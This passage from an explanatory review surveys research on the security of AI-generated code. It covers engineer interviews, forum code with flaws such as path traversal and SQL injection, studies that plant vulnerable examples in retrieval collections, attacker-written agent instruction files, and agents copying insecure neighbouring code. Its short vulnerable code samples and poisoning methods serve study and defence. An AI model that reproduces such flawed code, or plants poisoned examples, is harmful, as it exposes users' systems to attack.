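Most engineers rated their trust in AI tools between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several compared the AI to a junior colleague whose work they had to review. Yet the paper reports that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the agent, although they had just discussed it in the interview. (One passage gives the number as 12 of 14.) Only two engineers noticed a security problem that was not mentioned in the task description.

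One of the two was adding a page on which users edit their own profiles. The agent's code took the user's identity from the data that the browser sent. The difference between this and the safe version can be a single line of Python:

```python
user_id = request.json["user_id"]
user_id = session["user_id"]
```

The first line accepts whatever number the visitor sends, so anyone can change another person's profile by sending that person's number. The second uses the identity the server recorded at login. An engineer who tests the page with their own account sees the same result with either line. The participant who caught the flaw had about a year and a half of professional experience, and more senior participants missed critical flaws.

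The other successful engineer asked the agent, after it had finished its task, whether any security concerns remained. The agent responded with protection against attacks that overload a server, which he said he had not thought of. This check takes one sentence and little security knowledge, but no other participant tried it.

Bappy and colleagues found no link between engineers' security performance and whether they started working before or after AI tools became common. But only two of the 14 people succeeded, so the study could hardly have detected a link.

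They also conclude that AI assistants have moved security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. The study can't show that AI caused this, because it had no group working without AI. Long before these tools existed, developers were leaving security out of their searches, including nearly everyone in the Android experiment by Acar and colleagues. The engineers' first requests may therefore reflect an old habit rather than an effect of AI.

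Some participants did believe the tools had changed them. One said he had become lazy and that security "considerations take a backseat in my head". Others had developed precautions. One had stopped his agent from changing files without permission after it repeatedly made unwanted edits. Another wrote an instruction file with rules for code style and error handling before starting the task. Such precautions give an engineer more control over the agent, but a rule about code style would not have prevented the profile flaw.

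### Why distrust does not keep insecure code out

In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 46% of respondents said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, while 33% said they trusted it. The great majority of respondents used these tools, so many must have used them despite doubting their output.

Developers can distrust AI suggestions and still accept insecure ones. A developer who doubts that a suggestion works can run it and find out within minutes. If it runs, they no longer have a reason to look further. The survey covered accuracy in general, and the people whom Klemmer and colleagues interviewed based their distrust mainly on code that had failed. Neither kind of distrust would lead someone to ask where the profile page gets its `user_id`. An engineer who rates an AI tool 4 out of 10 may run the same test, and accept the same flaw, as one who rates it 7.

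Surveys and interviews also can't reveal flaws people never noticed. Few of Klemmer's participants reported security problems with AI code, which could mean the code had few flaws or that they overlooked them. None of Bai's 15 interviewees had heard about the flaw in their project before the researchers told them. Although the code closely matched a forum snippet, only five said the flaw came from an outside source, and two could not remember how it got there. Klemmer and colleagues add that participants may have exaggerated how much they check and kept quiet about using tools their employers forbid.

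Observing developers avoids some of these problems but may make them look more careless than they are at work. One of Bappy's participants was satisfied with the agent's code during the session but said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". The sessions also ended before any colleague could review the code, so some of the flaws engineers accepted might never have reached a product.

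## Experiments with models that learn from or retrieve insecure examples

Forum code can reach a model through its training data or through retrieval. Retrieval is easier to test, because researchers can give a model the same request once with a safe example and once with a flawed one, then compare the results. To test training data the same way, they would have to train a large model twice, with and without the flawed code, which few can afford. Instead, they can pick a flaw that is common in old posts and check whether models reproduce it.

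### A flawed file server and its copies on GitHub

Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, followed one flaw from old posts to published projects and then to chatbots. It occurs in a short file server for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. In condensed form, the code looks like this:

```javascript
1  http.createServer(function (request, response) {
2    const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
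3    const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
4    response.end(fs.readFileSync(filename));
5  }).listen(8080);
```

Line 2 takes the path from a visitor's request, line 3 appends it to the path of the folder where the program runs, and line 4 sends back the file. If the program runs in `/home/myapp`, a request for `/photo.jpg` returns the photo in that folder. But two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a request for `/../../etc/passwd` returns a system file that visitors should never see. This flaw is called path traversal (CWE-22). Line 4 also loads the whole file into memory, so a request for a huge file can crash the server.

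The oldest copy the researchers found was posted in 2010 on GitHub Gist, a service for sharing short pieces of code. A developer commented in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Others repeated the warning in 2014 and 2018, and both times someone replied that the code was safe. The researchers think these people had tested it with a browser or with curl, a common command-line tool. Browsers and curl remove the dots from the address before sending the request, so the attack seems to fail, but an attacker can use a tool that leaves the dots in.

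The code also appeared in several programming courses and, in 2015, in Mozilla's community documentation, where nobody fixed it until 2022. It reached Stack Overflow in late 2015 and was still vulnerable there when the researchers checked. On another Stack Overflow page, a developer suspected the flaw but could not confirm it, and the code remained on the page.

To count the copies, Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for files with the pattern's typical keywords and found 40,546 projects. A static analyser flagged 8,397 files. The researchers ran as many of these programs as they could in isolation and tried to use the server to read a text file they had placed outside the program's folder. They succeeded with 1,756, which is much stronger evidence of danger than matching code alone. The count is probably too low, because when they manually started 30 popular projects on which the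 automatic method had failed, nine were vulnerable.

Sixty-three of the 464 projects that received a full report fixed the flaw. Some maintainers said they used the server only for development or testing.

The study did not trace each project to a particular post. Joining the requested path to a folder is an obvious way to write a file server, so some of the 1,756 developers probably made the mistake on their own.

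### Chatbots that wrote the same file server

The researchers then asked eight chatbots, or different settings of the same chatbot, to write a file server without add-on libraries. They repeated each request ten times and attacked the resulting programs:

| Request | Vulnerable programs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 |
| Now make it secure (same conversation) | 42 |
| Write a secure file server (new conversation) | 56 |

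GPT-3.5 and one setting of Microsoft's Copilot never produced a safe program, even when asked for one. The task was harder than usual because the request to avoid libraries ruled out ready-made file servers that already check paths.

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the copies on GitHub and in forums had "contaminated" the models. That is plausible, since models learn from public code and this code was widespread. But the test didn't include a model trained without the pattern for comparison. Such a model might also write the obvious version and fail to handle the dots, as a person might. The results show that these models produce the same flaw as the forum code, but not where the flaw came from.

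Lack of ability does not explain the result either. The researchers had GPT-4 write patches for the vulnerable projects and explicitly told it to reject any request containing two dots. It produced 1,600 patches that passed their automatic checks, though it often needed more than one attempt.

### ChatGPT's code and Stack Overflow's answers

If a model simply repeated forum answers, its code should have the same flaws. In an early comparison, *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) took Java questions from the collection that Chen and colleagues had labelled. They gave the full text of each question to ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, and compared its code with the forum's. They checked both with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which needs code that compiles, and this reduced 1,429 answers to 108 pairs of snippets.

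CodeQL found 248 flaws in ChatGPT's snippets and 302 in Stack Overflow's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). However, that test treats the flaws as independent, although one Stack Overflow snippet had 24 of them. When the researchers compared the two snippets in each pair, the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). ChatGPT also had more snippets with at least one flaw, 87 compared with 83. Some of the flaws were code quality problems that an attacker may not be able to exploit, such as a comparison that is always true.

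The types of flaw are more informative than the totals. Only about a quarter of the distinct flaws appeared in both snippets of a pair. ChatGPT's code had more hard-coded passwords and keys than the forum answers (36, compared with 20), but it had no instances of a random-number flaw that appeared 16 times in the forum answers. So GPT-3.5 was not just repeating the answers to these questions, although it may have learned its flaws from other posts. The model dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

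### How retrieval finds an example

A retrieval system ranks the documents or snippets in a collection by how well they match the user's request. It then adds the best matches to the model's context, usually next to the request.

BM25, a common formula for ranking snippets, scores each one by the words it shares with the request. Rare words count for more than common ones, and the formula corrects for length so that long documents don't rank higher just because they contain more words. BM25 is good at finding exact text, such as a function name or an error message.

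The other common retrieval method uses embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system treats each list as an arrow and ranks snippets by the angle between their arrow and the request's, smallest first. This can match "read a line typed by the user" to a function that shares none of those words.

Neither method checks whether the code is safe. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `gets`, a C function that reads a line of text without limiting its length, so a long line can overwrite other data in memory. A snippet that uses `gets` may be the best match for a request to read a line, and the model may then use `gets` too.

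### Models given a vulnerable example

Lin and colleagues tested this with 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python. For each function they had a vulnerable version, a repaired version and a short description, which served as the request. The collection at first held only the repaired versions. The researchers then added vulnerable functions that resembled each request and measured how often the models wrote vulnerable code. Each model received one retrieved example per request:

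| Model | Retrieval method | No vulnerable functions added | One added per request | Nine added per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Embeddings | 26% | 42% | 47% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Embeddings | 18% | 34% | 37% |
| CodeLlama | Embeddings | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Embeddings | 25% | 44% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | BM25 | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | BM25 | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| CodeLlama | BM25 | 27% | 33% | 37% |
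| DeepSeek-Coder | BM25 | 28% | 33% | 35% |

According to the paper's summary, a single vulnerable example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code. But CodeLlama's code was vulnerable 29% of the time without one, so the example added 19 percentage points.

The effect is larger when the model sees a vulnerable example. With one vulnerable function added, the embedding method retrieved a vulnerable example for only 38% of requests. If nothing changed for the other 62%, the vulnerable examples raised the rate among the affected requests by 40 to 50 points. BM25 retrieved a vulnerable example for only 5% of requests, which explains most of the difference between the two methods. It retrieved so few mainly because it was poor at finding relevant code. It put the right function first for only 14% of requests, compared with 79% for embeddings.

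The exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern, because the model that judged whether the code was vulnerable was right about 80% of the time. False alarms probably contributed to the baseline rates, which look suspiciously high for models that were usually given a repaired version of the requested function. The BM25 results also show a sign of error. With nine vulnerable functions added, Llama 3's rate rose by 11 points, although only 7% of requests retrieved a vulnerable example. The examples could affect only those requests, so something else must have caused part of the rise.

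Lin and colleagues also found more vulnerable code when the retrieved example was closer to the request. These results combine all four models and both retrieval methods, with five vulnerable functions added per request:

| Similarity of example to request | Retrieved examples that were vulnerable | Generated code that was vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 20–40% | 9% | 32% |
| 40–60% | 14% | 35% |
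| 60–80% | 28% | 42% |
| 80% or more | 42% | 53% |

The researchers suggest that a model follows an example more closely when the example nearly solves the task. This is plausible, and people do something similar with code they can paste. However, the closest examples were also vulnerable far more often, because the researchers had chosen vulnerable functions that resembled the requests. The table therefore can't show how much of the increase comes from similarity itself.

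### How far the result applies to ordinary retrieval

All four models are older and answered a single request without tools. They could not run the code, search for another example or read a warning. They also had limited ability to write secure code unaided, so they may have depended more on the example than a current model would.

Examples planted to match a request also overstate ordinary exposure, because an insecure forum answer is rarely a near-copy of the function a developer wants. In another condition, Lin and colleagues added vulnerable versions for a fifth of the collection without considering the requests. The embedding method then retrieved a vulnerable example for 9% of requests, and the models' rates rose by 6 to 10 points instead of 16 to 19. Ordinary exposure could still be high for some subjects. In the sample by Chen and colleagues, most Java answers about encrypted connections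 were insecure.

A model that retrieves a flawed example doesn't always write flawed code. It may ignore the example, repair it or write the code another way. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), a later study of planted examples, therefore measures separately whether the example reached the model and whether the code had the intended flaw.

Tampering with documentation does not always make the generated code less secure overall. In *ImportSnare* (2025), a static analyser found about as many security problems in code from models given altered documentation as in code from models given the originals. But the alterations were designed for a different attack, so this result does not show that documentation with insecure examples is harmless.

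### Forum comments as a security review

Stack Overflow also contains security warnings, which can help a model if they are in its context. *SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) uses the forum to check code after a model has written it. Its database contains 43,338 Python answers and 2,000 C answers, each with at least one comment that includes a security-related word, such as "vulnerable" or "deprecated". SOSecure uses BM25 to find answers whose code resembles the model's, adds them to the context with their comments, and prompts the model to review its code and fix any flaws.

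Searching after the code exists has an advantage. A request such as "run a command from a web page" is unlikely to lead to a discussion of security, but the finished code contains the names that people warn about. In one example, the model had written:

```python
command = request.args.get("command", "")
subprocess.call(command, shell=True)
```

The first line takes text from a visitor, and the second passes it to the system's command interpreter. SOSecure found an answer with a comment that warned against `shell=True`, and the model changed the second line to:

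```python
subprocess.call(shlex.split(command))
```

A visitor can no longer attach a second command to the first, but can still choose which program the server runs. The code is safer than before but still not safe enough for a public website. CodeQL stopped reporting the flaw, so the experiment counted it as fixed.

The researchers tested the system on code that CodeQL had flagged. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, revised it under different conditions. The table shows the share of flaws that CodeQL no longer reported, with totals worked out from the published percentages:

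| Source of the code | Flaws | Asked to review | Also told the type of flaw | Given forum discussions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM, a Python benchmark | 53 | 49.1% | 58.5% | 71.7% |
| LLMSecEval, Python | 23 | 56.5% | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| LLMSecEval, C | 15 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| LMSys, real conversations with chatbots | 240 | 37.5% | 45.8% | 96.7% |

Forum discussions gave the best result in every row, and CodeQL found no new flaws in the code revised with them. But the 96.7% fix rate comes mostly from one type of flaw. Of the 240 flaws from real conversations, 188 were code injection (CWE-94). SOSecure fixed all 188, while the model fixed only 66 when told the type of flaw. Both methods fixed 44 of the other 52, so the discussions did better than naming the flaw only for code injection.

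Many of the 188 may have been the same simple mistake. The paper classes `debug=True`, which turns on debugging tools in the Python web framework Flask, as code injection and notes that it appeared in many examples. Changing `True` to `False` fixes it.

### What the discussions add

Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2026), in *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision*, tested whether a model improves its code simply because it is asked to look again. They had the model revise code from real conversations without any forum text. This fixed 41.2% of the flaws, compared with 96.7% when the model had the forum discussions. The paper describes the same system and repeats the fix rates for the three Python sets and the C code, so it does not independently confirm those rates.

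The researchers argue that comments help because they explain why code is dangerous, whereas a CWE label only names the problem. The `shell=True` example fits this explanation well. In another example, the model's code used `pickle`, a Python format that can run an attacker's code when a program loads the data. The forum comments warned against a different function, `eval`, which the answer's poster had replaced with `pickle`. The model still switched to JSON, a safer format, but only when it was given the discussion.

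Other cases fit the explanation less well. One comment retrieved for code with `debug=True` praised the setting as useful, but the model still turned it off. The model must have already learned that the setting was dangerous, so the discussion may have helped mainly by pointing the model to that line. Researchers could separate this effect from that of the comments' content by giving the model the same answers without their comments, or unrelated posts of the same length. Neither paper reports such a test.

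Comments can also be out of date. One recommended an old version of TLS, and the model's revised code still allowed that version. When nobody in the retrieved discussion had mentioned a problem, the model often missed it too. Results were mixed for path traversal, the flaw in the Node.js file server. With forum discussions, the model fixed four of six cases in the Python part of LLMSecEval, compared with none when it was asked to review the code without them. In C, it fixed none of three.

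It is also unclear how often the revised programs still worked. Most of the test sets had no functional tests, and the 2026 paper reports that the researchers inspected only ten programs from each dataset.

### Why comments help a model when warnings did not deter people

Fischer and colleagues found that warnings had not kept popular insecure snippets out of Android apps, but many developers probably never saw the warnings. SOSecure searches for answers with security comments and gives them directly to the model.

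The model's task also differs from the developer's. A developer with a certificate error wants to get rid of it, and a warning gets in the way. SOSecure prompts the model to look for security flaws, and the password-storage experiments showed how much such a request can change the code people write.

Heeding a warning also takes more work for a person, who has to give up working code and find a replacement. The model writes the replacement in the same reply, and in these tests it did not have to get the new code to run. An agent that revises code and then sees a test fail would be closer to the developer's situation.

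People might therefore benefit just as much from comments in the same circumstances, as Fischer, Xiao and colleagues' test of the modified forum suggests. The file server's history also shows that a warning has to be convincing. Developers dismissed the warning for years because their own tests seemed to prove it wrong, and a comment with a working attack might have convinced them.

### Retrieving secure examples and guidance

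A retrieval system can also offer safe code from the start, but a safe example does not help much if it addresses a different problem. In *RESCUE*, Shi and Zhang (2025) compared several methods on 94 programming tasks with functional and security tests. One method, SecCoder, retrieves the secure example most similar to the request. Their own system, RESCUE, starts from the same 704 repaired vulnerabilities but processes them first. A model summarises the repairs for each CWE class as short guidelines, such as "use `yaml.safe_load()` instead of `yaml.load()`". A program then cuts each example down to the lines relevant to the repair.

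Across six models, the average secure-and-correct rate was about 58% without retrieval, 57% with SecCoder and 64% with RESCUE. Removing the guidelines and the trimming from RESCUE lowered its rate by 10 or 11 points in each of the three models tested. The researchers think unrelated parts of a full example, such as code for connecting to a database, distract the model and make it harder to find the right example.

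In the same experiment, a method called INDICT, in which models criticise each other's code, raised the share of GPT-4o mini's programs that passed the security checks from 69% to 86%. But the share that passed the functional tests fell from 81% to 37%. Without the functional tests, INDICT would have looked like the best method. Some of the programs that SOSecure fixed could also have stopped working correctly, although the researchers saw no sign of this in the programs they read.

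*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5 from April 2026, and the older Llama 3.3. The tasks covered 12 uses of Java's security libraries, including encryption and certificate checking, which an empty TrustManager disables. The researchers generated 23,760 programs and looked for mistakes such as fixed keys, weak ciphers and too few repetitions when turning a password into a key.

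Without help, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs (those that compiled and used the required library) had at least one such mistake, as did 58.5% of Llama's. When an embedding method retrieved five passages from official documentation, security guides, checked examples and descriptions of common mistakes, the rates fell to 6–14% for GPT-5.5 and 26–30% for Llama. This improvement is much larger than SecCoder's, probably because the passages were about the libraries that the tasks required.

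The most useful kind of passage depended on the model. Llama made the fewest mistakes with code examples. GPT-5.5 did best with descriptions of mistakes to avoid, and the researchers found none of the known mistakes in its 1,016 valid programs. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the descriptions came from an earlier study that also supplied the tasks and the criteria for judging them, so the model had in effect been told which mistakes the researchers would check for.

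Lu and colleagues removed insecure examples from their collection before the experiment. Their results therefore show what good documentation can do for a fairly recent model, but not what happens when the model retrieves a flawed page.

### Current agents and flawed web pages

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that tests the security of the code a current coding agent writes after reading flawed documentation or web pages during a task. Lin and colleagues tested flawed examples on old models without tools. Lu and colleagues used a newer model, but they gave it safe material and it answered one request at a time.

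*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) examines instruction files written by an attacker, such as ones that present removing security checks as a project convention. It also cites earlier evidence that tampered development resources can make agents run an attacker's commands. But agents use instruction files as directions for how to work, whereas they are free to reject an example on a forum page. The closest evidence on ordinary flawed examples is from Sun and colleagues, who found that insecure code already in a project made agents' new code less secure.

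An agent with web access could do better or worse than the older models. It may open several pages, notice that they disagree and choose the official documentation. It may also search only for an error message, find code that removes the error and stop when its test passes. Researchers could give an agent the same task once with each of two versions of a web page that differ only in the flawed lines, and run functional and security tests on the code it writes.

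## Experiments with coding agents in projects that contain insecure code

Researchers have already made this kind of comparison with project code instead of web pages. They keep the task fixed, change only whether similar code nearby is secure, and test the code the model writes.

### Copilot and the function above the cursor

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, ran an early version of this experiment with GitHub Copilot, which at the time only completed code at the cursor. In a Python file for a mailing list, Copilot had to write a function that removes an e-mail address from all subscriptions. An unsafe and a safe version of such a function can differ as little as this:

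```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '%s'" % email)
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

The first line allows SQL injection. The second sends the address separately from the command, so the database treats it only as data.

The researchers changed one thing in the file at a time and requested 25 suggestions for each version. They discarded suggestions that were not valid code:

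| Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Secure database function added above | 0 of 18 |
| Vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 |
| "in a secure manner" added to the comment | 10 of 25 |
| Comment added saying that someone had fixed an SQL injection flaw | 12 of 25 |

Copilot's model continued a file in the way that best matched the code already there, and a file with one unsafe database command is likely to contain another. Adding a comment that asked for secure code did not help.

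Pearce and colleagues warn that their samples were small and their files artificial. Small differences in the table mean little, since replacing "remove" with "delete" in the comment raised the number of vulnerable suggestions from 6 to 9. The difference between 0 and 17 is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it comes from a single task, and the researchers did not check whether the suggestions worked.

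### Editors that suggest the next change

Newer code editors can suggest a developer's next change unprompted, and the developer accepts it by pressing Tab. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined what these editors send to the model, which includes recent edits, recently viewed files and related code from elsewhere in the project. In one incident they cite, a developer briefly opened a configuration file that contained a secret key, and the editor later suggested the key in plain text in other code. This continued even after the developer added the file to the editor's ignore list.

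The researchers built test cases from insecure Java code in popular GitHub projects. They kept the code at the cursor harmless, put an insecure pattern or a secret somewhere else in the context, and checked whether it appeared in the suggestion. They tested Zeta, the open model behind the Zed editor, and then repeated a sample of the cases by hand in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Trae and Zed:

| Location of the insecure code or secret | Zeta, 100 trials | Four editors, 40 trials |
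|---|---|---|
| A file the developer had viewed | 70% | 78% |
| The developer's recent edits | 33% | 55% |
| An edit the developer had undone | 100% | 90% |
| A helper function in the same file | 80% | 100% |
| Test code in another file | 100% | 100% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers designed each case to trigger the problem, and they don't present the rates as estimates for everyday work. They also did not run the same cases without the insecure code, so the models might have written some of these flaws anyway. When Zeta had to fill in missing cryptographic code without any insecure example, it used a weak method 90% of the time.

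The results for secrets are more convincing. A model cannot produce a particular password by chance, so if it suggests one that the developer has just deleted, the password must have come from the context. The editor sends the model a record of recent edits, which still contains the password after the developer deletes it from the file.

The results for recent edits are less consistent. Zed did not carry over the insecure pattern in any of its ten trials, but Zeta, the model it uses, did so in a third of trials when the researchers ran it directly.

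In a survey by the same team, 81% of 269 respondents said they had noticed insecure suggestions of this kind, but only 12% said they explicitly checked the security of what they accepted. Most checked whether the code worked, as developers did with forum code.

Unlike these editors, an agent chooses which files to open, so Lyu and colleagues treat their results as untested hypotheses about agents.

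### The same task with secure and insecure neighbours

Sun and colleagues tested agents in two settings. In the first, the agent writes the backend (server side) of a web application from a specification. The 96 tasks cover 24 applications, each in four programming languages. One application, TemplateForge, stores text templates and lets users import a template from a file on the server. If it accepts any path, a user can import private files, the same path traversal flaw as in the Node.js file server.

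The researchers placed up to five finished applications in folders next to the one where the agent had to write its code. The agent did not need these applications for its task, and the basic prompt did not mention them. Each application had a secure and an insecure version, and both worked. The researchers compared the code the agent wrote when the other applications were secure, when they were insecure and when there were none.

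The researchers had two models generate the neighbouring applications and repaired those that did not work properly. For each type of flaw, they prepared a patch that makes the application secure when applied and insecure again when removed, so the two versions differ only in the code that matters for security.

The second setting uses five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC. Each task starts from a known memory flaw with an existing fix and an input that crashes the program. The researchers replaced the code that had contained the flaw with a placeholder. The agent receives a short description of what the missing code should do, with no mention of the flaw.

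Each project also has code elsewhere that does something similar. The researchers made two versions of each project, one where this code follows a secure pattern and one where it follows an insecure pattern, which gave 20 pairs of tasks. They did not make a version without the similar code, because the agent needs the surrounding code to do the task.

### Testing with working attacks

Sun and colleagues attacked the finished programs instead of using a static analyser. To test the web applications for path traversal, they placed a marked file outside the permitted folder and tried to read it with several disguised paths. To test password storage, they searched the application's database for plain-text passwords or weak hashes. In the C and C++ projects, they ran the program on the input that had triggered the original flaw and recorded whether it crashed.

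Testing a program by attacking it avoids most of the false alarms that made the counts of insecure forum snippets uncertain, because a successful attack shows that the flaw is real. A program that withstands the attack may still be insecure, since another input might succeed.

The main measure is the secure-and-correct rate:

secure-and-correct rate = programs that pass the functional tests and withstand every attack ÷ all programs the agent wrote

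An agent cannot raise its rate by writing programs that refuse all input, because those fail the functional tests.

For the C and C++ tasks, however, "correct" means only that the project compiles. Code that compiled but did the wrong thing could pass, as long as it didn't crash on the one test input. The researchers used the same rule for both versions of each project, so the comparison is still useful, but the rates may be too high.

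### A missing bounds check in OpenSC

One of the tasks shows how the copying works. OpenSC manages files on smart cards made by different companies. The agent had to complete a function that builds the path for a new file on one type of card, and a neighbouring file contains a similar function for another type. In condensed form, the secure version of the neighbouring code looks like this:

```c
1  p = &file->path;
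2  *p = profile->df_info->file->path;
3  if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2) {
4    sc_file_free(file);
5    return SC_ERROR_INTERNAL;
6  }
7  p->value[p->len++] = (u8) (file->id / 256);
8  p->value[p->len++] = (u8) (file->id % 256);
```

The program stores a path in a fixed-size block of memory. Lines 1 and 2 start the new path with the parent folder's path, and lines 7 and 8 add the new file's two-byte number. If the parent's path already fills the block, lines 7 and 8 would write past the end of the block and overwrite other data. Lines 3 to 6 prevent this by stopping with an error when there is too little room. The insecure version lacks these four lines. Both versions give the same result for a path of normal length.

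GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running in the Codex agent, opened the neighbouring file in both versions of the project. In the insecure version, it wrote that the neighbouring code had the same pattern and that it was applying that logic. Its code had no length check, and the test input crashed the program. In the secure version, it wrote that it was applying the block "verbatim". Its code included the check, and the program did not crash.

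The agent did almost the same thing in both runs. Its messages never mention the length of the path, so the secure result isn't evidence that it noticed the danger.

### How much the nearby code mattered

Sun and colleagues ran three agents on the backend tasks. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each agent's secure-and-correct rate and its rate without neighbours. I have not rounded the published figures, and I calculated the others from the published averages.

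| Agent's model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Insecure neighbours lowered the rate for every agent and secure ones raised it, but the effects were small. Each agent wrote 288 programs per condition, so Opus 5's drop of 2.1 points amounts to about six programs, a difference that chance could produce. The fact that all three agents shifted in the same direction is better evidence than any single figure. When the researchers told agents to follow the style of the existing services, five neighbours had a larger effect than one, whether the neighbours were secure or insecure.

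The effect was much larger in the C and C++ projects. Across five models, the secure-and-correct rate was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure, with gaps ranging from 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell the most, from 91% to 42%. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, also did worse with insecure code nearby.

The 35.4-point difference is between secure and insecure code, so the comparable figure for the backend tasks is 7.8, not 3.4. Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to how much the agent needs the existing code. It can write a web application without reading the neighbouring code, but it has to read the surrounding C code to complete a function that fits it.

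The size of the task may also affect how secure an agent's code is. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had six agents rebuild code that had once contained a real vulnerability, by filling in a function, rewriting a whole file or rebuilding a larger part of the project. The agents produced fewer working programs on the larger tasks, but for every model, the share of solutions that were both secure and correct was at least as high on the largest tasks as on the function tasks, and for some it was higher. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap leads the agent to write the original flawed version again, but they did not test this by changing the surrounding code.

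### Flaws that apply to the new task

An insecure project might make an agent's work worse in general if the model matches the overall quality of the code it reads. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving agents neighbouring code with types of flaws that could not occur in the application they had to write. The security of the agents' code showed only small and inconsistent changes, even when they were told to follow the existing style.

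In a stricter test, the new application could have the flaw under study. Its neighbours had secure code where that flaw could occur, but they had one other type of flaw. The changes were again small and inconsistent. When the neighbours had the same type of flaw as the one under study, successful attacks increased most for poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting.

So the agents mainly picked up particular ways of doing a job. An agent that has to store passwords can use nearby password code as an example, but it can't reuse anything from nearby code that handles file paths carelessly. For a maintainer, the most urgent flaws to fix before giving an agent a task are therefore those in code that does a similar job.

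### "Follow the style" and "be careful"

The researchers then added instructions to the prompt. In one, they asked the agent to explore how the existing code was organised and follow its structure and style, a request that can also appear in an instruction file. In another, they told it to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. A third was a general reminder to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities.

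| Instruction | Gap between secure and insecure C and C++ projects |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful, or general security reminder | 11 to 32 points |

Asking agents to follow the project's existing style increased both the benefit of secure examples and the harm from insecure ones. In the backend tasks, it doubled GLM 5.3's loss from nearby insecure code, from 4.5 to 9 points. The request doesn't mention security, but an agent has no clear way to separate a project's style from how the project builds database commands.

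In the backend tasks, warning agents to be careful had mixed results compared with giving no instruction. It brought Opus 5 back to its rate without neighbours, partly helped GLM 5.3 and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure neighbours also helped less with the warning than with the request to follow the style. Sun and colleagues conclude that the warning made agents rely less on existing code without making them better at rejecting the insecure parts. This fits the warning's wording, which mentions possible bugs but not where they are. Part of the difference between the two instructions may come from removing the style request, which had strengthened the effect of good examples.

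The general reminder, by contrast, raised the secure-and-correct rate considerably even without neighbours, and adding secure neighbours then helped little or not at all. If the reminder already leads an agent to write a safe database command, an example of one helps less.

Making the similar code secure helped GPT-5.6 Sol more than the reminder did. In the insecure C and C++ projects, the reminder raised its rate from 42% to 68%. Making the similar code secure raised it to 91% without the reminder, and doing both raised it to 100%.

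### Security reminders in other experiments

A reminder costs one sentence, so its effect matters beyond projects with insecure examples. Wu and colleagues repeated their 450 tasks with a sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Secure-and-correct rate without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
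| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Three of the four models improved by 15 points or more, and how often their code worked changed little. Most tasks still ended without a secure, working program. The reminder hardly helped when preventing a flaw required a decision that the task description left out, such as which data a reply may reveal. A length check needs no such decision because it is part of the code the agent is already writing.

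More detailed instructions can have side effects. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two agents build 100 web applications each, with and without a paragraph of specific security requirements. With the paragraph, security scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application. But the applications declared roughly twice as many outside packages, which led to more warnings about known flaws in those packages. The requirements covered passwords and login sessions, and agents often added code for these even to applications that had no users. The scanners' findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities.

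Security instructions can also make programs fail. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, a 2025 benchmark of agents on real-world tasks, kept its security reminder short partly for this reason. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), an agent wrote web applications in two Python frameworks. With security requirements in the prompt, the share of working programs that withstood every attack rose from 70% to 83% in one framework and from 75% to 84% in the other. But the number of programs that both worked and withstood every attack fell from 16 to 15 in the first framework and from 18 to 16 in the second. These drops are too small to show that the requirements did harm, but there is no sign of an overall benefit.

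### Agents that could find the flaw they had written

Lack of knowledge is an obvious explanation for insecure code, and Sun and colleagues tested it. They took C and C++ code in which an agent had reproduced the original flaw and continued the conversation in two separate copies. In one, they asked the agent to review its code for bugs. In the other, they asked why it had written the code that way. They also checked whether the agent's final message, before either question, had warned the user about the flaw:

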